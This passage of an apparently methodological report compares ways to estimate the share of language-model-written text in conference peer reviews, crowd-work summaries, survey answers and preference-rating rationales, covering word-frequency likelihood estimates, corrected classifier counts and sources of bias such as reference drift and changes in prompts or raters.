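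If both figures are right, they still support a weaker conclusion, that the share of fully generated reviews at least doubled. If models wrote 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews, they wrote at most about 10.6% of the reviews in full, assuming that model-written reviews are no shorter than others. The true share could be as low as zero, so the rise to 21% may have been much more than a doubling. The share of model-written sentences must also have risen, since the fully generated reviews alone would contain at least 21% of the sentences.

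The conference organisers, by contrast, had to decide which reviewers to punish. ICLR said it would use detectors only to select reviews for examination by area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers. Its policy lets reviewers use models if they disclose it, and holds them responsible for whatever they post. ICLR's response therefore concentrates on reviews with false claims or invented references, some of which a person may have written unaided. A count of model-generated reviews doesn't measure how many reviews have these faults.

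### Using the likelihood method on single reviews

Two papers from 2026 apply the likelihood method to one review at a time, which turns it into a detector. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* estimates α for each review and flags the review as model-assisted if the estimate is above 15%. This rule flagged 15.5% of reviews for ICLR 2024 and 26.7% for ICLR 2025. It also flagged 49% of the ICLR 2025 metareviews, in which area chairs sum up the reviews and justify a decision.

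A single review contains too little text for this to work well. Liang and colleagues' estimate for ICLR 2024 had a 95% interval of ±0.2 points from 27,992 reviews. Scaling by the square root of the number of reviews would make the interval for a single review about 167 times as wide, or ±33 points. The same calculation for their human-written ICLR 2023 reviews gives about ±14 points. These rough figures suggest that a 15% threshold will miss many partly assisted reviews and flag some human ones.

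The paper's borrowed word frequencies add another source of error because they come from abstracts, in which authors describe their own work, while reviewers praise and criticise someone else's. Suppose people use "valuable" more often in reviews than in abstracts, and models favour the word when paraphrasing abstracts. Every human review that contains it would then look a little more like a model's. Other words could push the estimate the other way. Liang's tests found small errors, but they used frequencies from reviews, so they don't show how large this error is.

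At NeurIPS, the flagged share fell from 20.9% in 2024 to 16.9% in 2025. Reviewers may have used models less, or they may have switched to newer chatbots that use fewer of the old marker words. The review form also changed between those years, which could have changed the vocabulary.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, used word frequencies that better matched the text being tested. Liang and colleagues had measured these frequencies on reviews, and the 2026 study applied them to reviews from the same two large conferences. It first excluded any review with no word from a list of terms that models use unusually often. This is a weak filter, because the list includes ordinary words such as "further", "particularly" and "unique". The likelihood method then flagged 9,775 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, about 15% of the total, and 5,884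 from NeurIPS 2023 and 2024, about 18.5%.

Wu and colleagues justify the borrowing by saying that the data are similar and that the average error in the earlier tests was below 5%. The human text is similar, but the model text is a worse match for ICLR 2025, because it came from a version of GPT-4 released in June 2023 and reviewers had newer models by then. The error figure doesn't apply, because it was measured on estimates for large collections and is little guide to the error on single reviews. The paper also gives no cutoff for α, so readers can't tell how much model text a flagged review contains.

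*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* flags 22.5% of reviews for ICLR 2024 and 2025 combined, while Wu and colleagues flag about 15%. Both use the same formula on largely the same reviews, so the difference must come mostly from the word frequencies, the filter and the cutoffs, none of which depends on what reviewers did.

The table collects the ICLR estimates.

| Source | Reviews | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
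| Liang and colleagues | 2024 | Sentences a model wrote or substantially changed | 10.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | 2024 | Reviews, estimated for the whole collection | 16.3% |
| *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* | 2024 | Reviews with an estimated α above 15% | 15.5% |
| *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* | 2025 | Reviews with an estimated α above 15% | 26.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2024 and 2025 | Reviews flagged as assisted, no stated cutoff | about 15% |
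| Emi | 2026 | Reviews classified as fully generated | 21% |
| Emi | 2026 | Reviews with any model involvement | over 50% |

Even researchers confuse the share of sentences with the share of reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* cites Liang and colleagues as finding model use in up to 17% of reviews, but that figure is their estimate for EMNLP sentences (16.9%). They estimated 24.0% for EMNLP reviews.

### Did the model also choose the score?

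A review contains a numerical score as well as text, much as a preference label comes with a rationale. Emi found that average scores rise with the degree of model involvement, and concludes that reviewers are using models to judge papers as well as to write the reviews. Emi argues that if reviewers used models only to phrase their own opinions, their scores would match everyone else's. But the scores could also differ because reviewers who use models are more lenient or received different papers.

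*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* rules out the second possibility by comparing reviews of the same paper. For human-written papers at ICLR, scores in flagged reviews were 0.24 points higher on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. When GPT-4o reviewed a sample of ICLR 2025 papers by itself, its scores for human-written papers were 1.62 points higher than those of the human reviewers, and nearly all were 6 or 7 whatever the paper's quality.

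The gap for real flagged reviews is about 15% of the gap for GPT-4o alone. If each flagged reviewer had either copied a score like GPT-4o's or given the score they would have given anyway, about one in seven would have copied. This estimate is rough because wrongly flagged human reviews make the gap look smaller, more lenient reviewers would make it look larger, and other chatbots may score differently. Still, it suggests that most people whose text looks model-assisted did not simply copy a model's score.

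Wu and colleagues also found that flagged reviews in their ICLR sample discussed originality and clarity less often than unflagged ones. However, the unflagged reviews came from conferences before ChatGPT, so some of the difference may be due to changes in the papers or in the reviewing instructions.

### From sentences to raters

Suppose 1,000 reviewers each write one review of 20 sentences, and a model wrote 2,000 of the 20,000 sentences. Those sentences could have come from 100 reviewers who had a model write their whole review, or from 500 reviewers who each had it write four sentences. The model-written share of sentences is 10% in both cases. But from the first case to the second, the share of reviews containing any model-written text rises from 10% to 50%, and the share written entirely by a model falls from 10% to zero.

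| Measure | A tenth of reviewers use a model for everything | Half of reviewers use it for a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a model | 10% | 10% |
| Reviews entirely from a model | 10% | 0% |
| Reviews more than 15% from a model | 10% | 50% |

The conversion also depends on the length of the reviews. Emi found that model-assisted reviews tend to be longer, as did Wu and colleagues. If the 100 model-written reviews in the first case were twice as long as the others, models would have written 18% of the sentences, but the share of reviewers using them would still be 10%.

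The rationale is the most useful unit for preference data because each one accompanies one preference label. Counting sentences would give more weight to raters who submit longer rationales, and model-written rationales may well be longer. Because rationales are so short, it matters little if a model wrote only part of one.

The share of raters who use a chatbot matters too, since a rater who always asks one may bring its preferences into hundreds of labels. An auditor who knows which rater wrote each rationale can estimate α from all of that rater's rationales together. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, raters wrote about 19 rationales each on average, or perhaps 30 sentences. That may be enough to distinguish a rater who uses a model for everything from one who never does, but not to identify one who uses it for a fifth of their work.

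An audit also needs to define how much model use counts, and the definition used for peer reviews may not suit rationales. Having a model correct the grammar of a long review leaves most of its adjectives unchanged, but it could change half the words in a 15-word rationale by a rater who writes in a second language. An auditor who wants to exclude proofreading should therefore repeat the proofreading test on rationales before relying on the estimate.

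## Correcting a classifier's count: survey answers and crowd work

A classifier that misjudges many individual texts can still give a good estimate of how many texts language models wrote, if the auditor knows how often it errs and corrects for those errors. Medical researchers make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Most estimates of model use in surveys and crowd work rely on classifiers or similar flags instead of word frequencies, but few include this correction.

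### From flags to a share

The simplest method is plain counting. A classifier gives each text a probability of being model-written, the auditor flags every text above 50%, and the estimate is the share flagged. How far off this is depends on two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of model texts that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags. If the true fraction is α, then

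flagged share = α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR.

With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, the classifier flags 2% of a dataset that contains no model text and 41% of one that is half model text. The flagged share matches the true share of model text, α, only when α is about 9%, because false positives and false negatives are then equal in number.

The corrected count solves this equation for α, as *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) shows:

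α = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the same classifier flags 12% of a dataset, the corrected count is (12 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 12.8%. In 1,000 texts, that means 128 model texts, of which the classifier catches about 103, and 872 human texts, of which it wrongly flags about 17. This is the one-word formula with the classifier's flag in place of the word. It works with any yes-or-no signal whose error rates are known, including signals that don't come from the text, such as whether the rater pasted the answer.

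Suppose the FPR among these raters is actually 6%, perhaps because they write more formally than the people whose texts the auditor used for testing. The estimate falls to (12 − 6) / (80 − 6) = 8.1%. If instead the TPR is 60%, the estimate rises to 17.2%. A four-point error in the FPR therefore changes the estimate about as much as a 20-point error in the TPR, because the FPR applies to the human-written texts, which are the majority.

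In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (2020), Gelman and Carpenter warn that estimates for rare diseases can be highly sensitive to uncertainty in the test's error rates. In a coronavirus study in Santa Clara County, California, for example, only 1.5% of the sample tested positive, so a false positive rate of 1.5% would have explained every positive result. The researchers' 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. A reanalysis, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), widened it to between 0.3% and 2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. When an auditor expects little model text in a dataset, the estimate can be just as sensitive to uncertainty in the classifier's error rates.

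A third method averages the classifier's probabilities instead of turning them into flags. The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that a model wrote 30% of the texts that receive a probability of 30%. But calibration depends on the mix of texts. The word in the earlier example appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of model sentences. In a test set that is half model text, a model therefore wrote 83% of the sentences with the word and 49% of those without it. If an auditor applies these probabilities to the earlier dataset, where the true share is 10%, they average 49%. The likelihood method avoids this error because it computes the probabilities at the same α that it is estimating. Without that step, averaging works well only if the classifier separates the two kinds of text so cleanly that nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1.

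The corrected count doesn't depend on the mix, but it assumes that human texts in the dataset resemble the human test texts in the features the classifier uses, and likewise for model texts. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this prior probability shift, where the proportions of the classes change but each class stays the same. An auditor can estimate the error rates by cross-validation, as *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) describes, repeatedly training the classifier on part of the labelled text and testing it on the rest. Testing on held-out text avoids underestimating the errors, but it doesn't help if the raters write differently from everyone who wrote the labelled text.

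*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) suggests a way to check the assumption. If it holds, every classifier should give the same corrected count, apart from sampling error. Significantly different counts suggest that the assumption is wrong.

### Summaries written for pay

One study applied all three methods to the same data. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. The instructions didn't mention language models. The researchers trained a small language model to detect model text, using summaries that crowd workers had written for a 2019 study and summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

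| Method | Estimated share of model-written summaries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Corrected count | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

The published version reports 161 workers and the preprint reports 168, but both give the same three estimates. The estimates probably come from the larger sample, since 33.3% is 56 out of 168 and doesn't match any whole number of workers out of 161.

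The close agreement is little evidence that the classifier was right, because all three numbers come from the same scores and the error rates in the correction come from the classifier's own training data. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) notes that rates estimated this way may have a large bias. On the researchers' own texts, more than 99% of the classifier's flags were correct, and it caught more than 96.5% of model summaries. With so few measured errors, the correction changed the estimate only slightly, roughly as much as assuming no false positives and a TPR of 94% would. If Prolific workers in 2023 wrote more like a chatbot than the 2019 workers did, all three estimates would be too high.

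The researchers' check on copying and pasting is better evidence, because the classifier didn't have that information. It flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text but only 9% of the others. This suggests that the FPR could be well above zero, even though the classifier was detecting something real. If everyone who didn't paste wrote their own summary, the FPR for that group was 9%. Applying that rate to all the workers, with a TPR of 94%, lowers the corrected estimate to about 29%. Some people may have retyped a chatbot's answer, in which case the FPR was lower and the original estimate is closer to the truth.

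Veselovsky and colleagues also ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on these summaries, and it flagged 28.5%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because it is an uncorrected count from a detector with different error rates. In an earlier test, GPTZero caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. If it caught 60% here and never flagged a human-written summary, the true share would be about 48%. Ten summaries are far too few to rely on, but the example shows why a count is hard to interpret without the detector's error rates.

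That earlier test comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West ran the same task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing platform. Their widely known estimate that crowd workers used models for 33–46% of summaries rests on 46 summaries from around 1 June 2023. The range comes from two thresholds for the same classifier, which gave 15 summaries a probability above about 98% of being model-written and 21 a probability above 50%. The sampling intervals for these counts run from 20% to 61%. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that the problem was common.

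In a second Prolific experiment, with 720 workers in nine groups, Veselovsky and colleagues compared three measures of model use. In the group with no restrictions, the classifier's average was 27.6%, while 15.8% of workers admitted to using a model. Strict rules that flag impossibly fast work, or the stray blank lines that copying from ChatGPT's website could leave behind, gave a figure of 10.9%. In a group directly asked not to use a model, the classifier's average was 24.0%, but only 3.0% of workers admitted to using one. The groups had only about 80 people each, so these differences are imprecise, but they suggest that a ban can reduce admissions much more than use. A questionnaire is therefore not a reliable estimate of α when a buyer's contract forbids models.

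### What the survey studies measured

Asking people whether they used a language model works better when they have less reason to lie. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants reported using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that the roughly 800 participants all came from Prolific, and that the researchers promised them that admitting model use wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies. About a quarter said they sometimes used a model, and fewer than a tenth said they did so very frequently.

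The 34% is the share of people who used a model, and the share of answers written by models must be lower. If the occasional users (25% of the sample) used a model for one in five of their answers and the frequent users (9%) for four in five, models would have written about 12% of the answers.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero also compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with their own set of model-generated answers. The generated answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups, so an auditor can look for these traits.

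*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025), by Zhang, Katoh and Pei, uses that uniformity. They asked chatbots the survey questions in advance, then scored how similar each respondent's answer was in meaning to the chatbots' answers. With a strict threshold, this flagged 0.16% of the answers in surveys from before ChatGPT and 2.12% in later ones. False alarms are rare at that threshold, but nobody knows what share of model-written answers the method catches, so the true share could be much larger than 2%. With a looser threshold, it flagged more of the old answers than the new ones.

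Their other method was to ask a language model whether each answer came from an AI. They tried this on seven surveys. Four dated from 2021, so every flag in those was presumably a false positive. The table gives the average share flagged for each model. The last column gives the corrected count, calculated from these averages. It is a lower bound on α because the calculation sets the unknown TPR to 100%.

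| Model used as detector | Flagged, 2021 surveys | Flagged, 2023–24 surveys | Corrected lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |

Zhang, Katoh and Pei report only the uncorrected counts and emphasise the one from GPT-3.5, which had the fewest false positives. The correction narrows the range from 25 points to 12 and might suggest that about a quarter of the recent answers came from models.

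The correction assumes that every survey has the same FPR, but results from individual surveys contradict this. In a July 2023 survey about energy, GPT-3.5 flagged 48.7% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged 32.1% of the same answers, less than its average for surveys from before ChatGPT, so its corrected count would be negative. The FPR may differ partly because answers in the energy survey averaged 14 words, compared with about 30 in the older surveys. Even among the 2021 surveys, the FPR of GPT-3.5 ranged from 1.2% to 13.9%. For a 2024 survey in which GPT-3.5 flagged 18.2% of the answers, the lower bound is 17% with the smallest of these rates and 5% with the largest.

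*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), by Xu and Malkin, relies on respondents' behaviour instead of their text. In July and August 2025, they surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged respondents who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted to using a model. In the basic five-minute version, these criteria flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

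The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 19%. It doesn't show that model use on Prolific has fallen since 2023, because summarising a medical abstract is more tedious than giving an opinion and the flags were different. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of respondents had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Xu and Malkin couldn't correct the counts because they had no known cases to measure their error rates on.

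Suspected model users also did worse on a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had read the survey. Only 67.4% answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Yet all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The researchers suspect that some people paste in a chatbot's text for the open questions and click through the rest. Most of the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so the platform may explain part of the difference. Still, a preference label with a model-written rationale may be a person's careless click rather than the model's choice.

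Some studies only detect suspicious answers. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues read 487 answers from four Prolific surveys and judged 98 of them, or 20%, to be suspicious. They then ran a commercial detector on the same answers, but at least 263 were too short for it to process. In a survey of software professionals, the detector gave 12 answers a 100% probability of being AI-generated, but the human reviewers had considered nine of those genuine. Neither count gives a reliable estimate of α, because there are no error rates for the reviewers or the detector.

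The newest of these detectors, from Wang, Mamaev and Leckie's *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (September 2026), looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers. They had language models imitate the respondents to three pre-2020 surveys in several ways. In the hardest version, a model read a real person's answers, wrote a profile of that person and then filled in the whole survey in character. The best existing detectors did little better than chance at telling these imitations from the real respondents, with an average AUROC of 0.61. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen model respondent higher than a randomly chosen human.

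The new detector raised this to 0.75 by measuring the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely the answers match the questions, and how many questions the respondent answered. People often skip optional questions or write two-word answers, and the models did so less often. The detector needs no training, only a few respondents known to be human for comparison. This is a hard test, and may be harder than what most auditors face now, since Xu and Malkin found no respondents using automated browser agents in mid-2025.

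Wang, Mamaev and Leckie don't estimate a fraction, and their detector would be a poor basis for one. At an FPR of 5%, it catches 27.7% of model respondents, so the correction divides by the difference between those rates, just 0.227. If 10% of a survey's 500 respondents were models, the detector would flag about 7.3% of all respondents. The corrected estimate would be 10%, with a sampling interval of about ±10 points. If the real FPR were 7%, the true fraction behind that 7.3% would be about 1%. Confirming that the FPR is 5% and not 7% would take hundreds of known human respondents, many more than the detector needs.

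The table separates the studies that give a fraction, however rough, from those that only detect.

| Study | What it gives | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific | Fraction, with and without correction | Summaries | 33–35% |
| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, Mechanical Turk | Fraction, uncorrected | Summaries | 33–46% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Fraction, from self-reports | People who have used a model in surveys | 34% |
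| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | Fraction, uncorrected | Answers | 31%, against 6% in old surveys |
| Xu and Malkin | Fraction, uncorrected | Respondents | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk |
| de Souza Santos and colleagues | Detection only | Answers | 20% judged suspicious |
| Wang, Mamaev and Leckie | Detection only | Respondents | AUROC of 0.75 in the hardest setting |

### Why surveys are harder than peer reviews

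No published study appears to have applied the likelihood method to survey answers. Xu and Malkin review earlier attempts to measure language model use in surveys and crowd work. The attempts they list used self-reports, classifiers, comparisons of similar texts, and records of copying and pasting, but none used word frequencies.

One obstacle is that many answers are short. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the median answer to a typical open question was 12 words for people they didn't suspect of using a model and 31 for those they did. An answer of 12 words may contain one adjective or none. Restricting the analysis to answers long enough for a detector would overrepresent model answers, which tend to be longer.

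There are also far fewer survey answers than reviews. If a review has about 20 sentences and a survey answer has two, then 200 answers contain about 1/1,400 as many sentences as the ICLR 2024 reviews. Liang and colleagues' interval of ±0.2 points would then widen to roughly ±7.5 points. Even that is too narrow if each respondent answers several questions, because answers from one person aren't independent.

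The last obstacle is that a new survey, such as one about drones, has no archive of earlier human answers. A conference asks its reviewers for much the same thing every year, so its old reviews show how people write when they answer those questions. For a new survey, the auditor has to borrow human text from other surveys. This is risky because FPR can differ greatly between surveys, as the tenfold difference among the 2021 surveys shows. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie likewise found that their detector did noticeably worse when the known human respondents came from a different survey.

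Preference rationales are also short and often have no archive. But a large project collects so many, all written to the same instructions, that sampling error is a minor concern. The main difficulty is finding out how these raters write without a model.

### Choosing between a classifier and word frequencies

Both methods need human text and model text that resemble the dataset. The corrected count needs enough to train a classifier, plus separate text to measure its error rates. An auditor who buys a detector doesn't need the training text but still needs the test text. Measuring an FPR of about 2% to within one percentage point takes about 800 rationales known to be human. In the example with 12% flagged, that remaining error in the FPR alone makes α uncertain by about ±1.1 points.

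The auditor could pay raters to write those 800 rationales under supervision, but the raters may write differently when watched. Xu and Malkin tried to collect answers of known origin by telling 88 student volunteers whether to use a model, but concluded that the setting was too different from online crowd work.

Reducing each text to a yes or no loses very little information when the texts are long, because a good classifier makes almost no errors on them. It loses more when the texts are short, because each rationale may contain only weak evidence. The likelihood method adds that evidence up, while a classifier with a 50% threshold treats a text with a 45% probability of being model-written the same as one with a 1% probability. In the one-word example, that threshold flags nothing, so the true and false positive rates are both zero and the corrected count can't be calculated. Moving the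 threshold, as *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* describes, can make the estimate more stable, but it doesn't recover all the lost information.

No study has directly compared the two methods on survey answers or rationales. The closest evidence is Liang and colleagues' test on peer reviews, where BERT did much worse than the word-frequency method on an unfamiliar conference, even after correction. An auditor with enough labelled rationales can run both methods. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error allows, at least one of them is wrong for these raters. Agreement is less informative when both methods rely on the same human texts, because raters whose own writing is more like a chatbot's than those texts are would raise both estimates.

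## What makes the estimate wrong, and how to check it

Every estimate of α compares the dataset with a human reference and a model reference, and extra data can't make up for an error in either.

### What one reference can establish

Let F(x) be the share of sentences of type x in the dataset. The mixture model is then

F(x) = (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x).

If the auditor knows both P and Q, and they differ for at least one type of sentence, only one value of α fits. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) proves that an estimator can find this value given enough text, however much the two distributions overlap.

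Now suppose the auditor has model text but no human text. P(x) is unknown, but it can't be negative, so F(x) must be at least αQ(x). This holds for every type of sentence, which gives an upper bound:

α ≤ the smallest value of F(x) / Q(x).

With only human text, the same reasoning says that F(x) is at least (1 − α)P(x), so

α ≥ 1 − the smallest value of F(x) / P(x).

(Strictly, "smallest value" should be "infimum", because a ratio can approach a limit without reaching it.)

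The estimate of 10% in the one-word example needs both the human and the model reference, because either one alone leaves a wide range of possible values. People use the word in 1.0% of sentences, models use it in 5.0%, and it appears in 1.4% of the dataset. With only the model reference, α is at most 28%, the smaller of F/Q for sentences with the word (1.4/5.0 = 0.28) and for those without it (98.6/95.0 = 1.04). It would be exactly 28% if people never used the word. With only the human reference, 1 − α is at most 0.996, the smaller of F/P for sentences with the word (1.4/1.0 = 1.4) and for those without it (98.6/99.0 = 0.996). So α is at least 0.4%, the same lower bound that Kobak and colleagues' excess-vocabulary method gives.

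*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) shows how much the upper bound overestimates α. The bound equals α + (1 − α)r, where r is the smallest value of P(x)/Q(x). People use the word a fifth as often as models do, so r = 0.2 and the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The bound is exact only if r is zero, which requires some kind of sentence that models write and people never write. Researchers then call P irreducible with respect to Q.

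The lower bound is exact if there is something that only people write, a condition called irreducibility. Suppose that 20% of human rationales contain a misspelling, that no model rationale does, and that the auditor finds misspellings in 18% of the dataset. Then α = 1 − 18/20 = 10%, and the auditor needs no model text to calculate it. But if some raters retype a chatbot's answer and introduce misspellings, the true α is higher, and the auditor can't tell from the dataset whether that happened. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that irreducibility isn't in general testable from the mixed data alone.

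Bounds from human text can be very loose. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) applied the excess-vocabulary method to 398,296 abstracts. For 2026, the best single word gave a lower bound of 16.1%, a set of words gave 33.0%, and Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gave 72.1%. All three could be correct lower bounds, since each assumes only that the earlier trend predicts how people would have written without models.

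### When people start to write like chatbots

That assumption fails if people pick up words from chatbots. Suppose people now use the word from the example in 1.2% of their own sentences. Then α = (1.4 − 1.2) / (5.0 − 1.2) = 5.3%, and an auditor who still relies on the old human text will report nearly twice the true value. This is one form of reference drift, in which people's writing or the models they use have changed since the auditor's reference text was written.

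The best evidence that people pick up words from language models comes from unscripted speech, where nobody can paste a model's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the usage rates of other words that had previously followed the same pattern. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44% more than this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Its use later fell to 15% below the estimate, while the use of "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high.

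In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its preferred word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. This shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot within minutes, but it doesn't show whether they keep using them for months.

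*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) draws a more cautious conclusion about speech. It found a moderate rise in most words associated with AI but no significant rise for "delve", and couldn't attribute the changes to language models. Yakura and colleagues have the stronger design because they used comparison words to estimate what would have happened without language models. Neither study measured how raters write.

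In the science and technology podcasts, use of the 36 words that early GPT models favoured most peaked at a median of about 50% above the expected level. In the one-word example, a 50% rise would take the human rate to 1.5%, which would more than explain the surplus without any model text. An estimate based on hundreds of adjectives should be less affected, because the rise was concentrated in the words that models favour most.

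The size of the error also depends on how distinctive a word is. If people's use of it rises by a proportion d, the estimate rises by roughly d / (q/p − 1). A 20% rise therefore adds about five percentage points when models use the word five times as often as people, but only 0.4 points when they use it 50 times as often. This kind of drift has little effect on estimates based on highly distinctive words, as long as models keep using them.

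Drift produces a high estimate on text that people certainly wrote themselves, so the most direct check is to collect such text and run the estimate on it. A weaker check is to see which words occur together. Someone who has only picked up a few fashionable words should keep most of their old ones. But in Lee's 2026 abstracts, a verb that was going out of use appeared in 7.3% of abstracts with a rising marker word and in 12.7% of the others. This suggests that whole abstracts changed style at once, as they would if a model had written them, though Lee notes that an author who had adopted the whole style would produce the same pattern.

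### When models or prompts change

The model reference goes out of date too. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" became rarer in research abstracts soon after people identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024, while "significant" kept rising. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that "crucial" appeared in 3.5% of abstracts from the publisher MDPI in 2022, 9.9% in 2024 and 7.9% in 2025, while "enhance" rose from 3.2% to 8.9% to 11.6% over the same years.

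So far, most markers have lasted. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 14,484 words and found that 796 surged after 2022, while only 71 rose and then dropped. Another 199 declined significantly, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". The declining words are useful to an auditor because a rater who edits a chatbot's answer may delete "delve" but is unlikely to add "good". Geng and Trotta likewise recommend paying more attention to words that were already common, including those that models avoid.

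A marker word can become less common because newer models use it less or because raters edit it out. The auditor can easily correct for a change in the model by generating new text from it. Editing is harder to correct for, because new text from the same chatbot will still contain the word, and the estimate will be too low.

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when the model corpus comes from a different model than the text being measured. They built the corpus with GPT-3.5 and tested it on ICLR mixtures in which 10% of the text was model-written. The estimate was 12.1% when GPT-3.5 had also written that text. It rose to 14.7% when GPT-4 had written it, probably because GPT-4 used the marker words even more. The largest error in these tests was 5.4 points. An outdated corpus can therefore make the estimate too high as well as too low.

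The estimate may be wrong if different model corpora give clearly different results. To check, an auditor should build corpora from several chatbots available when the raters worked. Lee's results suggest that a model's release date matters more than its developer. In a comparison of five models from three providers, a Korean model from late 2024 used the words that had peaked in abstracts that year.

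The prompt used to generate the text also affects the estimate. Liang and colleagues tested their estimator on reviews that GPT-4 had written from a much more detailed prompt. When the true share was 10%, the estimates were between 9.9% and 10.5%. When it was 25%, the least accurate estimate was 21.1%. These results are reassuring, but both prompts were for ordinary reviews, and neither included instructions to hide that a model had written them.

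A request for a different style can distort the estimate much more. In his dissertation, Liang describes a test in which ChatGPT rewrote its own college admission essays in "literary language". Detection rates across seven detectors fell from as high as 100% to at most 13%. A rater might ask for something simpler, such as a short, casual answer. Suppose that half the model sentences in the one-word example come from raters who do this, and that only 1.0% of those sentences contain the word. The dataset's rate falls from 1.4% to 1.2%, and the estimate falls from 10% to 5%. This method can't detect the missing half, even with more sentences.

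Lee converted the Korean vocabulary shift into estimates under different assumptions about how authors used models. If authors had a model draft the abstract, the estimated share for 2026 was 77–97%. If they had it rewrite a draft, the estimate was 66–90%, based on two of the most affected words. Light polishing couldn't explain the observed vocabulary even if every author had done it. An auditor who gets an estimate above 100% can likewise conclude that the model reference doesn't match what people did. The wrong prompt can also produce an estimate below 100%, and the auditor can't detect that error from the estimate alone.

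### When the raters or tasks change

An estimate can also go wrong if the mix of writers changes, even if each person writes as before. Suppose that native speakers use the example word in 0.8% of sentences and non-native speakers use it in 1.6%. If non-native speakers wrote a quarter of the sentences in the human reference, the overall rate is 1.0%. If they wrote half the sentences in the new project, the rate is 1.2% even if nobody used a model. This produces the same error as the drift example.

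The error could equally go in the opposite direction, because people who learned English later may use fewer of the words that models favour. Item-level detectors are clearly biased against these writers. Liang reports that seven detectors flagged more than half of a set of essays from an English test for non-native speakers, but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. The detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their word choices, so limited vocabulary was at least part of the reason for the bias.

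A word-frequency estimator doesn't necessarily share that bias. Liang and colleagues note that the reviewers in their validation tests included many non-native speakers, and the estimates were still accurate. They warn that a large change in the share of such writers could make the estimates less accurate. A buyer who knows the raters' first languages or countries can compare each group with human text from the same group. If this changes the overall estimate a great deal, the mix of raters was part of the problem.

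Changes in topic can also distort the estimate. If a project moves from recipes to software, "robust" and "efficient" will become more common whether people or models write the rationales. Lee had three language models independently judge whether each Korean marker word reflected style or subject. Keeping only the words that all three classified as style reduced the 33.0% bound to 14.7%. This may overcorrect, because models also use some topical-looking words more often than people do, but it shows how much the result can depend on word selection. The best remedy is to match the human reference to the dataset's tasks, for example by using older rationales about software for a software project.

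### Placebo tests and seeded mixtures

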